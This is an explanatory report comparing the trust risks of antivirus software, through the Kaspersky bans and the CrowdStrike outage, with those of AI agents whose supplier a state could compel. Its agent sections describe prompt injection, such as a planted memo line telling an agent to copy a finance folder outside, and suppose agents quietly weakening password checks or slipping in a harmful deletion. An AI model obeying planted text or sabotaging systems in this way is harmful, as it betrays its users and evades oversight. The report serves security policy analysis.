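# Trusting AI agents with privileged system access when a state may compel their developer

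## What privileged access lets software and AI agents do

Privileged access is permission to read, change or control parts of a computer system that ordinary programs and users cannot reach. Antivirus software needs a great deal of it because it has to open nearly any file, watch nearly any running program and stop whatever looks dangerous. Its maker also stays connected to the customer's machine and can change the product remotely. Anyone who installs antivirus software therefore trusts both its maker and whoever can give that maker orders. The US Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024) barred Kaspersky, an antivirus company run from Moscow, from selling its products to Americans because Russian law could oblige the company to help Russia's intelligence services.

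An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions on a computer, such as running commands or sending messages. Organizations let agents write code, look after servers and handle mail, often with the passwords and account rights of the employees who use them. Whether the reasoning for removing Kaspersky's software also applies to agents depends first on what each kind of software can do once it is running and who can change what it does.

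### User rights, administrator rights and the kernel

An operating system such as Windows gives every account a set of rights. An ordinary user can open their own documents and run the programs already on the machine. An administrator can also install software, read other people's files, create accounts and switch off security settings. A program normally inherits the rights of the account that starts it, so the same program can do far more damage when an administrator runs it than when an ordinary user does.

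The processor enforces a further division below the level of accounts. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that Windows applications run in user mode, where each has its own private memory and cannot access the data of other applications or of the operating system. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode, where all code shares a single memory space. A kernel driver (an add-on that runs inside the kernel) is therefore not isolated from the rest of the operating system, and if it crashes, the whole machine stops, whereas an application can crash without stopping the rest of the machine.

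Security companies have long put part of their products in the kernel. *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), from the American security company CrowdStrike, gives the reasons: a kernel driver can see programs start and files change across the whole machine, can block malicious programs, and loads early enough to catch malware that launches before ordinary software does. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows architecture, told CIO Dive that a driver can examine a new process and kill it before it has done anything, whereas user-mode software traditionally received the notification only afterwards. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, said that security software in user mode has the same privileges as the malware it is meant to stop, so the malware has an equal chance of switching it off.

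### One suspicious file

Suppose an employee downloads a program labelled as an invoice viewer on a machine that runs Microsoft Defender Antivirus. Defender first checks the file locally. It looks for signatures (recognizable traits of known malware), applies more general rules and small machine-learning models, and watches how the program behaves. These checks are enough for many files. When they aren't, according to Microsoft, Defender sends metadata about the file to Microsoft's servers. The metadata covers the file's size and digital signature, several hashes (short fingerprints computed from its contents), the address it came from, the program that launched it and some details of the machine. A verdict often comes back within milliseconds, and Defender can block the file from opening until then. Microsoft says this metadata contains no personal data, although its own examples include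 connection IP addresses and geographical location.

When the metadata is not enough to classify a file, the cloud service requests the file itself. By default, Defender uploads file types that rarely contain personal data, such as .exe programs, without prompting the user, and prompts before uploading others. Microsoft's servers can then scan the sample, run it under observation and classify it. Sending customers' files to the supplier is therefore an ordinary function of the product. An administrator can turn it off, but this weakens protection.

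Kaspersky built a comparable system, the Kaspersky Security Network. According to Kaspersky (2018), the product on a customer's machine reports suspicious activity to the cloud and gets an immediate answer if the threat is known. Unknown cases go to automated analysis, then to human experts if that analysis is inconclusive. If the code is found to be malicious, its details are available within minutes in a database that other customers' products can query; adding an entry to a traditional downloaded database took hours. Kaspersky's *Protection From a Cloud*, a simpler explainer, gives the delay as under a minute and says the company collected information about files, not the files themselves.

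How much that information reveals varies by product. For one scanning engine, Kaspersky lists file checksums and license and version details. For another product, its data statement includes the web address being checked and the page that led the user there. In 2018 the network's back-end servers were in Russia. By 2024, according to the Department of Commerce, the company was processing and storing North American users' threat data in Switzerland.

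The last step is the update channel, through which a supplier changes software or an online service after a customer has adopted it. Kaspersky says its antivirus updates include the signatures of known malicious files, the rules for detecting suspicious behavior, and changes to the settings of its machine-learning algorithms. Microsoft also continually adjusts Defender's detection logic. So the supplier decides from day to day what the product looks for, and few customers could review those decisions.

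### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, a routine update to the detection rules in CrowdStrike's Falcon software caused what CIO Dive calls the largest IT outage in history. Falcon includes a kernel driver that reads these rules from small files, which CrowdStrike sends out as new attacks appear. In February 2024 the company added a type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition listed 21 inputs, but the code that supplied them provided only 20.

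The mismatch caused no failures for months because every rule of that type accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never tried to read it. The test cases also accepted any value there, so they missed the error. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which specified a value for the 21st input. When Falcon tried to read that input, it read past the end of the list into memory it should not have accessed and crashed, which also crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic validator had let the rule through because it was also designed to expect 21 inputs.

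CrowdStrike's faulty file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices restarted endlessly. The outage hit airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services, and CIO Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. It took until July 29 for about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to come back online.

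The outage was accidental and involved no government, but it shows how widely and quickly an update can reach the most privileged part of a machine. CrowdStrike classes its rule files as configuration data, not code. Under Microsoft's certification program, testers examine each release of Falcon with the rule files current at that time, so they do not test rules released later. CrowdStrike has since begun to release rules in stages and let customers choose when to take them. The company was also lucky that the fault caused crashes, which are hard to miss. A supplier deliberately misusing its update channel could choose a change that leaves machines running and send it to only a few customers.

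On November 17, 2026, Microsoft's *What's next* announced the company's longer-term answer, a set of interfaces through which security products on Windows 11 can monitor and block activity from user mode. Bitdefender and Sophos planned their first products using these interfaces for the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike for early 2027. CrowdStrike's technology chief spoke of a way to "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, however, which suggests that the driver will stay for now. The new interfaces make the Department of Commerce's 2024 statement that antivirus software "necessarily operates at the kernel level" less true than it was. Leaving the kernel limits the damage from a crash, but it does much less to limit what a supplier could do on purpose, because the product still gets notice of file and program activity and can still block it, and the supplier still writes the updates.

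### The parts of an AI agent

An agent is built around a model, a very large set of numbers learned in training (the model weights) that turns input text into output text. The model cannot act on a computer by itself. A surrounding program, called a harness, passes text to the model and acts on its replies. The harness provides tools for tasks such as running commands, editing files and searching the web. Credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) give those tools access to email, code repositories and cloud accounts.

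What an AI agent can do depends mostly on the access of the person who starts it. *How Claude Code works*, the guide to the coding agent made by the American developer Anthropic, says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." An engineer who can restart the company's servers from a terminal gives the agent the same ability by starting it there.

Where the model runs matters as much as what the tools can reach. A hosted model runs on a supplier's servers, so users must send their data there. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it on their own machines. The same harness can often work with both. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) notes that users can point the agent at any server with a compatible interface. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on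 Codex CLI Internals* (2026) accordingly calls the program independent of any particular model.

An AI agent can run on a user's own computer while the model that chooses its actions runs in the supplier's data center. *Kimi Claw*, a 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines a service from Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, that has a feature for this arrangement. Users can connect an agent already running on their personal machine to Moonshot's infrastructure and power it with Moonshot's models. The agent has whatever access to files and apps it was given on that machine.

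### One task, step by step

An administrator might tell an agent to tidy a company's file server by archiving whatever no one has opened for three years and deleting duplicates. If the agent uses a hosted model and works as Codex does in Bolin's account, the harness first assembles a request. The request contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, the current folder, and the administrator's instruction. The harness sends the request to the supplier. The supplier's server adds a system message, whose content the supplier controls, and runs the model on the combined text.

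The model returns a command, perhaps one that lists every file with the date someone last opened it. The harness runs it on the file server and sends the output to the model, together with everything it sent before. By then several thousand file names have left the company, and a name like "layoffs-draft" reveals something by itself. The model then requests the contents of some files to tell true duplicates from later versions, and the harness sends those too. Bolin gives a less sensitive example, in which a user wants to add a diagram to a project's description file. The model returns a command to print that file, and Codex runs the command and sends the text to the model.

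The model then issues commands that move and delete files. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a closing message instead of another command. A person may or may not see each step. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, the program asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. In recent versions, however, interactive terminal sessions start by default in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky. Claude Code can undo its own file edits, but Anthropic warns that it cannot undo actions on databases and other remote systems.

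When an agent uses a hosted model, everything it reads goes to the model's supplier, and the commands it carries out come from the supplier. OpenAI lets some customers opt out of having their data stored, but the data still has to reach its servers. Customers also don't get the model's full reasoning. Codex receives a summary and an encrypted record that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Running an open-weight model in-house stops this flow of data to a supplier, but the model still determines which commands the agent runs, and the weights still contain whatever the developer trained into them.

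### Four ways to misuse the access

A supplier, or a government that directs it, could misuse this access. In Kaspersky's case, the Department of Commerce described four misuses the company could carry out, each of which has a counterpart for agents.

The supplier can copy data from a customer's machine. Kaspersky's products compare files on the machine with threat indicators, which the company can change daily. The department argued that someone could rewrite those indicators to search for sensitive documents instead of malware. Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia could see only data that they could not tie to an individual. The department answered that this was an internal policy, which the company's leaders could change at will. The supplier of an agent on a hosted model may not need to rewrite anything. When someone asks the agent to sort the contracts folder, the folder's contents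 reach the supplier, which only has to keep them.

Privileged access lets software and AI agents alter systems. An antivirus company could deliver malware inside a signature or code update. An agent asked to fix a failing login page could also weaken the password check in the same edit.

Privileged access lets a supplier reveal a customer's weaknesses to others. The department stressed that Kaspersky would not need to send any malicious code, since it knows which devices run which software and often learns of flaws in that software early. It could instead give government hackers a list of its customers' vulnerabilities. This is harder to detect than a doctored update, because nothing unusual happens on the customer's machine until the attack. An AI agent that reviews a firm's code for security holes produces much the same list, and if the model is hosted, the supplier automatically receives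 a copy.

A supplier can also withhold service. An antivirus company could delay signature updates to chosen customers, leaving them open to an attack that updated machines would stop. The supplier of a hosted model could cut a customer off or serve it a weaker model at a bad moment. The harm is greater when customers depend more on the service, and IAPS warns that low prices and a growing number of integrations could make reliance on Moonshot's agents hard to reverse.

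A reader's comment below Schneier's *2017 ODNI Memo on Kaspersky Labs* reproduces a memo in which American intelligence officials acknowledged that all antivirus software, not just Kaspersky's, has "persistent, invasive access" to the data on customers' computers. They considered Kaspersky different because of the government it answered to.

### How the two compare

| | Antivirus software | AI agent |
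|---|---|---|
| Level of privilege | Usually a driver in the kernel, with reach over the whole machine; on Windows 11 some of this work can now move to user mode | Usually the rights of the person who starts it, plus any credentials for mail, code and cloud accounts |
| Data sent out | File checksums, web addresses, details of the machine and of program behavior; sometimes whole files | Hosted model: the task, the output of commands and the contents of files the agent reads. Open-weight model run in-house: nothing has to leave |
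| Who can change its behavior, and how fast | The supplier, through updates; a new detection record can take effect within minutes | Hosted model: the supplier, on its own servers, with nothing for the customer to install. Open-weight model: whoever runs it. The maker of the harness can also send updates |
| How predictable its actions are | A fairly narrow set: scan, report, block, delete, update | Open-ended: any command its tools and credentials allow, chosen afresh for each task |

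An agent's lack of kernel access probably protects customers less than it seems to. An agent with an ordinary user's rights cannot tamper with the operating system, but much of what an organization wants to protect is in mailboxes, source code and cloud accounts, which anyone with a valid credential can reach. For example, an agent with administrator access to a cloud account can delete servers it has never run on.

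The deeper difference is that an agent's behavior is harder to predict than conventional software's. Anyone who noticed antivirus software emailing outsiders would suspect a problem, but an agent may send such emails as part of its job. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public for advice on agent security in early 2026, it limited the request to AI that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", as Hansen reported for MeriTalk. Such systems are meant to make changes, so a harmful change can look like ordinary work. The agent on the file server, for example, has been told to delete files. A reviewer would have to know what each file was for to spot the one deletion in four thousand that someone slipped in to destroy evidence.

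Agents are in one respect easier to monitor than Kaspersky's antivirus software. Claude Code writes every message, command and result of a session to a plain text file on the user's machine, whereas Kaspersky's threat indicators are proprietary. A company can read what its agent did if someone on staff has the time, but it is harder to find out why the agent did it.

### Misdirection by outsiders

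Parties other than the supplier can also turn an agent against its user. A model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness "prompt injection". NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, uses the term "agent hijacking" for cases where an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent is likely to read and the agent then takes harmful actions. NIST reports that many current agents are vulnerable to this.

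On the file server, the planted text could be a line in an old memo telling whoever processes the archive to first copy the finance folder to an outside address. IAPS describes a similar attack on agents built with OpenClaw, the open-source software behind Moonshot's service, in which the attacker hides instructions in ordinary-looking messages to trick an agent into handing over stored passwords. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the agent will read it, not influence over the developer or access to the update channel.

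The possibility also makes it harder to assign blame. In May 2026, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on agents that listed "accountability gaps" among the risks (CISA, 2026). If the finance folder reaches the wrong hands, the log may show only that the agent sent it. The company would still have to find out whether a planted sentence, a mistake or the supplier caused the agent to do so.

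## The orders against Kaspersky and the argument behind them

In September 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Kaspersky's products, and in June 2024 it banned the company from selling its antivirus software to Americans. Officials argued that the software could do great damage and that a hostile government could direct Kaspersky. Neither order depended on proof that the company had misused its access.

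### The directive of September 2017

Officials and members of Congress began to raise concerns about Kaspersky in early 2017. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). In March, a senator asked a panel of cybersecurity experts whether they would use Kaspersky's products. One said the company was "not an arm of the Russian government", while another would neither use nor recommend them. In May, six intelligence chiefs, including the directors of the CIA and the NSA, told a Senate committee that they would not be comfortable with the software on their own computers. In July, Eugene Kaspersky, the company's founder and chief executive, wrote to the Department of Homeland Security offering any information it wanted. The department replied in August that it would be in touch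 shortly, but the company heard nothing more until the department ordered the removal of its products.

Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01 on September 13, 2017. The department can use such directives to make agencies act against a "known or reasonably suspected" threat to federal information, so Duke did not have to show that anyone had done damage. According to CISA's *BOD 17-01*, agencies had 30 days to find and report any Kaspersky products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to start carrying out the plan. The directive applied to security products under Kaspersky's own brand. It did not cover national security systems, Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, or the company's threat intelligence and training services.

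Duke gave six main grounds. Agencies were using the products, and Kaspersky hoped to sell them more. Antivirus software has broad access that attackers can exploit. Kaspersky's products sent users' data to servers in Russia or accessible from there. Russia had attacked US government systems and would probably do so again. The company and its officials had ties to the Russian government, particularly its intelligence services. Finally, Russian law allowed those services to request or compel the company's help and to intercept traffic crossing Russian networks. Duke said classified material she had read also supported her decision, but outsiders cannot assess it.

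For Duke, the "crux" was that the Russian government could exploit the products' access, "whether acting on its own or through Kaspersky". She added that the risk existed whether or not anyone had already used the products maliciously. This made the order very hard for the company to rebut, because Russia could intercept data without the help of its managers, however honest they were, and a clean record could not rule out future misuse.

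Two days later, Kaspersky (2017) denied having improper ties to any government and complained that officials were treating a private company as "guilty until proven innocent". It added that helping a government spy on customers would be bad for business, since more than 85 percent of its revenue came from outside Russia. In a longer submission in November, the company argued that it posed no more risk than similar companies and that the department had relied on uncorroborated, anonymous sources. Duke confirmed the directive without changes on December 6, a week after her officials met the company.

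Fourteen agencies had found Kaspersky products on their systems, and some had removed them before the deadline. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, active federal licenses were worth less than $54,000 in total, about 0.03 percent of the American subsidiary's annual US sales.

### Section 1634

Congress soon passed a broader ban in Section 1634 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2018, the annual law that sets US defense policy. The ban took effect on October 1, 2018, and prohibits every part of the federal government from using any hardware, software or service that Kaspersky developed or provided "in whole or in part". Unlike the directive, it has no exception for military or intelligence systems, and its wording extends to Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

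Both measures applied only to the government's own use of Kaspersky's software. Banks and households could still buy it, although some shops decided not to sell it. Consumer Reports noted that Office Depot and OfficeMax had stopped selling it and were offering to uninstall it for free and replace it with a year of McAfee's antivirus. The ban on government use therefore lost Kaspersky some private sales too, even though no federal order required shops to act.

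### What the courts decided

Kaspersky filed separate lawsuits against the directive and section 1634. It argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. The district court dismissed both suits in May 2018, and a three-judge appeals court upheld the dismissals on November 30. Tatel (2018) wrote in the appeals court's opinion, *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, that the government conceded that section 1634 singled out Kaspersky, which left the question of whether the law punished the company.

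To decide whether a law is a punishment, courts compare it with historical punishments, look for evidence that legislators meant to punish, and ask whether the burden fits the law's stated purpose. The last test usually matters most. A law fails it only if the burden is so far out of proportion that the stated purpose looks like a pretext, so a law can pass even if a milder one would have worked.

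Tatel thought section 1634 passed easily. It was meant to protect federal computers, and experts had told Congress that Russia could get into them through Kaspersky's products, with or without the company's cooperation. Congress could not know whether the products would ever cause harm, but in Tatel's view it did not have to hold back until someone could prove damage. The court saw a "not insignificant probability" of the products compromising federal systems. Because such a break-in could have done great harm, it called removal "reasonable and balanced".

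The court did not quantify the probability or the harm. Its reasoning is like that for buying insurance, where a small chance of a very large loss can justify the expense. But the justification also depends on how much the precaution restricts, and in 2018 the restriction was narrow. As Tatel emphasized, the government had given up only its own use of the products, and everyone else remained free to buy them. In a case about banning the products for everyone, the same "not insignificant probability" would have to justify a much broader restriction.

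### The milder measures Kaspersky proposed

Kaspersky argued that Congress could have protected federal computers less harshly by sending the matter to the executive branch for debarment, the ordinary procedure for excluding a supplier from government contracts. Tatel replied that debarment applies only to future contracts, so it would have left installed copies in place. It also would not have fully stopped contractors from using the software in their government work, and Kaspersky would still have lost its federal sales.

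Another proposal was a ban with an expiry date, which the court thought would have protected the government less well. Kaspersky also suggested letting agencies use its products on condition that it stopped operating in Russia. The court rejected this because it would have replaced one heavy burden with another, so Congress's failure to choose it did not suggest an intent to punish. The judges did not decide whether leaving Russia would have made the products safe. Tatel acknowledged that this case was harder than earlier ones in which the same court had upheld restrictions on telephone companies, because those laws gave the companies a way to escape the restrictions and section 1634 does not.

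Kaspersky also complained that Congress had singled it out. Many cybersecurity companies operate in Russia, and Kaspersky said a fair law would have covered every supplier that does business there, has servers there or gives information to Russian intelligence. The court answered that Congress could reasonably have thought Kaspersky's Russian ties different "in degree and kind", since the experts had warned about Kaspersky. It relied on a 1977 case about a law that put Richard Nixon's presidential papers in government custody. In that case, the Supreme Court accepted that Nixon could be "a legitimate class of one" because only his papers needed urgent attention. Section 1634 also required a wider review of how the government removes suspect products, which the judges took as a sign that Congress was dealing with the most pressing case first.

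Kaspersky's arguments on the other two tests were weaker. The company compared the law to statutes that had barred former Confederates and communists from certain jobs, and argued that Congress had branded it disloyal. Tatel replied that a corporation does not suffer disgrace as a person does, and that the law amounted to "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". To show that Congress meant to punish it, Kaspersky cited public remarks by Jeanne Shaheen, the senator behind the ban, who had called the case against the company "overwhelming". The court read her remarks as concern about security, and said that one senator's words could not establish Congress's motive anyway.

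The court did not decide whether Kaspersky had helped Russia. The case ended before any trial, so no one tested the evidence. The judges used the record of congressional hearings "not for its truth, but for its existence", to establish what Congress had heard. No court ruled on whether the directive was lawful, either. Both courts dismissed the suit against the directive because cancelling it would have changed nothing while section 1634 remained in force. The case shows that Congress may stop the government from using a product because of a plausible risk, but it does not prove that Kaspersky was dangerous.

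### The 2024 ban on sales

The broader ban began with a referral from the Department of Justice in August 2021. The Department of Commerce demanded documents from Kaspersky in May 2022, sent it a provisional decision in October 2023 and received its written reply in January 2024. It announced the final decision on June 20, 2024. In *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security calls this the first action of its kind. The bureau used powers under a 2019 executive order to block technology transactions that pose an "undue or unacceptable" risk to national security.

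From July 20, 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with Americans for its antivirus and cybersecurity products. From September 29, it could no longer send updates to existing American customers or run the Kaspersky Security Network on their machines. The ban on reselling the software or building it into other products also took effect on that date. Campus Technology's *Federal Ban of Kaspersky Sales Cites 'Unacceptable' Security Risk* (2024) quotes official guidance that the ban protects US citizens and businesses wherever they are, including American companies' foreign branches.

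The 2024 ban exempts threat intelligence, training and consulting that are "purely informational or educational". CISA is wrong to say, on its page about the 2017 directive, that the ban has no exceptions. The exemption fits the government's reasoning, because a training course or a written report has no access to the customer's files and no update channel.

The government took two other steps that week. The Bureau of Industry and Security put three Kaspersky companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them, and the Treasury froze the assets of twelve executives, as IT Brew's *Kaspersky offers US clients six months of free antivirus updates* (2024) reported. The Treasury lifted the freeze on one of the twelve in December 2025. The Bureau based its listing on an accusation that the companies had cooperated with Russian military and intelligence authorities. The three findings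 behind the sales ban concern what Russia could make Kaspersky do, so the argument for the ban does not depend on that accusation being true.

Several other governments have restricted only their own use of Kaspersky's products. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Kaspersky fights Western sanctions* (2026) reports that Australia ordered the products off government systems in 2025 and Canada banned them from government mobile devices in 2023. Italy told public bodies to replace or restrict Kaspersky's software, while Germany's cybersecurity agency only issued a warning. Romania barred public authorities from buying antivirus products from any Russian or Russian-controlled supplier, a rule closer to the general law that Kaspersky had said Congress should pass.

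### The argument as premises

The government's case for removal has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Kaspersky's software has deep access to the machines it runs on, and the company can change the software remotely.
2. Kaspersky is subject to Russian jurisdiction and must help Russian intelligence when asked.
3. Russia has the intent and the ability to exploit this access against the United States.
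4. No safeguard that Kaspersky has offered reduces the risk enough.
5. The product must therefore go.

Kaspersky denied that it could deliberately collect sensitive data about Americans, but the Department of Commerce does not record the company denying that its products run with high privileges.

Kaspersky's position on Russian jurisdiction seems to have shifted. In 2017 the company said officials had misread Russian law, because the surveillance rules they cited applied to telecom companies and internet providers. In 2024, according to the Department of Commerce, it did not dispute that it was subject to Russian jurisdiction or that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. These positions are compatible, since a company can be exempt from telecom surveillance rules and still have to comply with FSB requests. But by 2024 Kaspersky was no longer disputing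 the premise that mattered most to the US government, that Russia could compel the company to cooperate.

The premise about Russia is that it attacks American computer systems and that it would use a Russian software company to do so. Few people doubt the first claim, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that neither side appeared to dispute the government's assessment of that threat. As public evidence of Russia's intent, the Department of Commerce cites criminal charges against six Russian military intelligence officers over destructive malware, but these charges do not show Russia forcing a domestic supplier to help. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, went further and said Russia had shown the "capability and intent to exploit Russian companies". In its reply, Kaspersky (2024) blamed the decision on the "geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns". The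 argument is meant to hold whether or not Russia ever used Kaspersky's products in this way, which is disputed.

Kaspersky fought hardest over safeguards. The company says it offered to let an independent reviewer check its products, updates and detection rules, and proposed changes to its American operations (Kaspersky, 2024). The Department of Commerce replied that reorganizing the American office would leave staff in Russia with the same technical access. It added that checks for malicious code would not prevent misuse that involves no such code, such as withholding updates. It found none of the measures against data collection "completely effective", a standard few security measures of any kind would meet. The department keeps the appendix with its detailed reasons confidential because it contains business information, so outsiders can follow the general argument but cannot check it.

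The conclusion also requires that removing the product do less harm than keeping it, a premise the list omits. The Department of Commerce addresses this only briefly, saying that software can protect individual customers without making the country safer overall. Kaspersky claimed that criminals would benefit most from the ban because customers would lose what it called the best protection in the industry. Some of this is salesmanship, but customers who replace good antivirus software with something worse, or with nothing, do become easier to attack. The Department does not try to measure that risk in its published decision.

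The argument also became simpler between 2017 and 2024. Duke's grounds included the company's ties to Russian intelligence. US intelligence officials still stressed those ties in CTIIC's *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users' Data to Russian Intelligence Collection* (2023), but the three findings behind the sales ban rely instead on Russian jurisdiction, the software's access to data, and the company's ability to install malware or withhold updates. All three would apply equally to any other Russian antivirus company, however honest its managers. That makes the argument easier to apply to other suppliers, and it weakens the appeals court's reason for letting Congress single out Kaspersky, which was that its ties were unusual.

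### The switch to UltraAV

Under the ban on updates, Kaspersky's software in the United States would soon stop detecting new threats. In early September 2024 the company announced that it would transfer its American customers, about a million people, to UltraAV, a product of the American company Pango. On September 19 it sent an update that removed its own software from customers' Windows computers and installed UltraAV.

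SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky's US Exit Sparks Outrage as UltraAV Takes Over Systems Without Consent* describes how customers reacted. Kaspersky had emailed them about the transfer to UltraAV, but many missed or ignored the message, and nothing appeared on their screens before the switch. One user turned on the computer in the morning and found a program from an unknown company that would not uninstall. Others said UltraAV came back after a restart or blocked legitimate programs. Kaspersky's support staff could offer little help because they had no instructions for removing it.

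Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, took the episode as proof that giving Kaspersky such access had been a huge risk: "They had total control of your machine." Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not object to Kaspersky removing its own product, but said that "installing a different AV without warning or consent is bananas". In a forum post quoted by TechRadar's *US Kaspersky customers report replacement antivirus forcibly installed following ban*, Kaspersky argued that the update spared customers a gap in protection. Pango made the same point.

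That concern was legitimate, because people who ignore emails about their antivirus software would probably have ignored a request to replace it. Kaspersky could still have asked first. According to Slashdot's *Kaspersky Defends Stealth Swap of Antivirus Software on US Computers*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, Mac and mobile users received instructions to install UltraAV themselves.

Joyce was right about the access. Kaspersky used its ordinary update channel to remove its own software from about a million customers' computers and install another company's, and many customers learned of it only afterwards. Other antivirus companies whose products update automatically could probably do the same. But the episode is not evidence about the Russian government, because Kaspersky had announced the deal in advance, the replacement was American, and the company was leaving the American market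 because of an American order.

Some Americans kept using Kaspersky's software after the deadline, according to Slashdot's *Some Americans Are Still Using Kaspersky's Antivirus Despite US Government Ban*, a summary of another TechCrunch report. The ban applies to Kaspersky and its resellers, and IT Brew noted that it does not stop Americans from downloading updates themselves. Users face no legal penalty, though the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that they continue at their own risk.

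## The evidence about Kaspersky and the criticism of it

Defenders and critics of the orders against Kaspersky often did not address each other's arguments because they wanted evidence of different things. Officials argued mostly from the company's access to customers' systems, its ties to the Russian state and Russian law, while Kaspersky kept asking for proof of misuse. Much of the public record shows that Kaspersky, or someone directing it, could have misused its access, and some of it concerns the company's ties to the state. Very little of it bears on whether anyone actually copied a customer's data, altered a system, passed on a system's weaknesses or withheld an update.

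### What the software made possible

The National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center (NCCIC), part of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote a risk assessment of Kaspersky's products dated August 29, 2017, two weeks before the directive. The department's court brief, *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Application for a Preliminary Injunction* (2018), cites the assessment to argue that customers who joined the Kaspersky Security Network agreed to send the company an especially long and sensitive list of data, and that Russian agents could disguise malicious code as a security update or withhold an update that customers needed. The department conceded that most of the features behind these risks were "common to commercial antivirus software and necessary to perform its function".

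Kaspersky hired a consultancy, Berkeley Research Group, to respond. The Internet Governance Project, which studies internet policy, reports that Berkeley's *Information Security Risks of Anti-Virus Software* (dated November 10) questioned NCCIC's findings, and that NCCIC answered with a second report affirming the case for the directive. The second report came out with Homeland Security's final decision in December, so Kaspersky could not respond to it beforehand. Kaspersky also objected that NCCIC is part of Homeland Security and could hardly be an independent judge.

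The complaint about timing is fair, but the exchange could not have settled much. The department was worried about who might use the software's powers, and a technical report can provide little evidence about that. The Internet Governance Project suggested a narrower study that would have been more useful. It would have examined whether data from federal customers really passed through networks run by Russian companies, which could have been measured.

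### Ties to the Russian state

The department's brief lists the company's connections to the military and intelligence services. Eugene Kaspersky graduated from an engineering school that the KGB oversaw and then worked for years for the Ministry of Defense. The chief operating officer had been a lieutenant-colonel in the Russian military, and the top lawyer had served in the KGB. The company held licenses from the FSB. According to public reports cited in the brief, it had also developed software with the FSB, and its technicians had worked alongside FSB technicians on investigations.

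Much of this is easy to check, and the company admits part of it. In a press feature reposted by the National Cryptologic Foundation (2018), Eugene Kaspersky acknowledges that his company has done work for the FSB. Current and former intelligence officials went beyond such facts in the same feature, doubting that the company could have grown so large outside Russia without cooperating with the authorities' aims. They were guessing from the company's success alone, and the same reasoning would count against any Russian company that did well abroad.

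Ties like these make informal cooperation easier, because an intelligence officer can phone a former colleague who is now an executive and leave no written record. But security companies in many countries hire former intelligence staff and help the police catch hackers, so the ties don't show that anyone at Kaspersky handed over customers' data.

### Manfra's testimony

On November 14, 2017, Jeanette Manfra, the Department of Homeland Security's assistant secretary for cybersecurity, testified before a House subcommittee. The transcript in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity* (2018) shows that she gave her most quoted answer under pressure. Lamar Smith, the committee's chairman, asked whether she knew of any breaches of national security that Kaspersky's products had facilitated. When she said she could not discuss that in an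 open hearing, Smith replied that he wanted only a yes or no, without specifics. Manfra then said the matter was "not conclusive at this time" and that the department did not currently have "conclusive evidence" of a breach. She wanted to finish a thorough review.

Kaspersky cited this in court as testimony that no conclusive evidence linked the company to any breach of federal systems. That is close to what she said, but it omits that she was speaking in public, that her review was unfinished, and that her wording did not rule out suggestive but inconclusive evidence. When Smith asked about a reported theft from an NSA worker, she referred him to the NSA.

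She had given more detail in an earlier answer, saying that about 15 percent of the agencies that had reported by then had found Kaspersky products. The department was working with those agencies to learn what information had passed through the machines, and so far it had found no cause for concern. This is weak evidence in Kaspersky's favor, though it comes from people who were investigating. Essye Miller, a cybersecurity official at the Department of Defense, likewise said she knew of no breach there.

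### The NSA worker's home computer

The Wall Street Journal published the most serious public allegation in early October 2017, about three weeks after the directive. It reported that an NSA contractor (other outlets call him an employee) had taken home highly classified files about how the United States breaks into foreign networks and defends its own, and had put them on a computer that ran Kaspersky's antivirus software. According to the Journal, Russian hackers targeted the computer after seeing which files the software had detected, and then stole a large amount of data. The Journal said the theft happened in 2015 and was discovered in the spring of 2016.

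A few days later the New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had hacked Kaspersky, found evidence that Russian government hackers were using the company's access to scan for classified American programs, and warned the United States. A congressman read part of the article aloud at Manfra's hearing. Smith described the Russian operation as a worldwide search for the code names of American intelligence programs. The Intercept's *How Russian Firm Might Have Siphoned Tools From the NSA* (2017) says government sources suggested to reporters that Kaspersky had colluded with the hackers or at least looked the other way.

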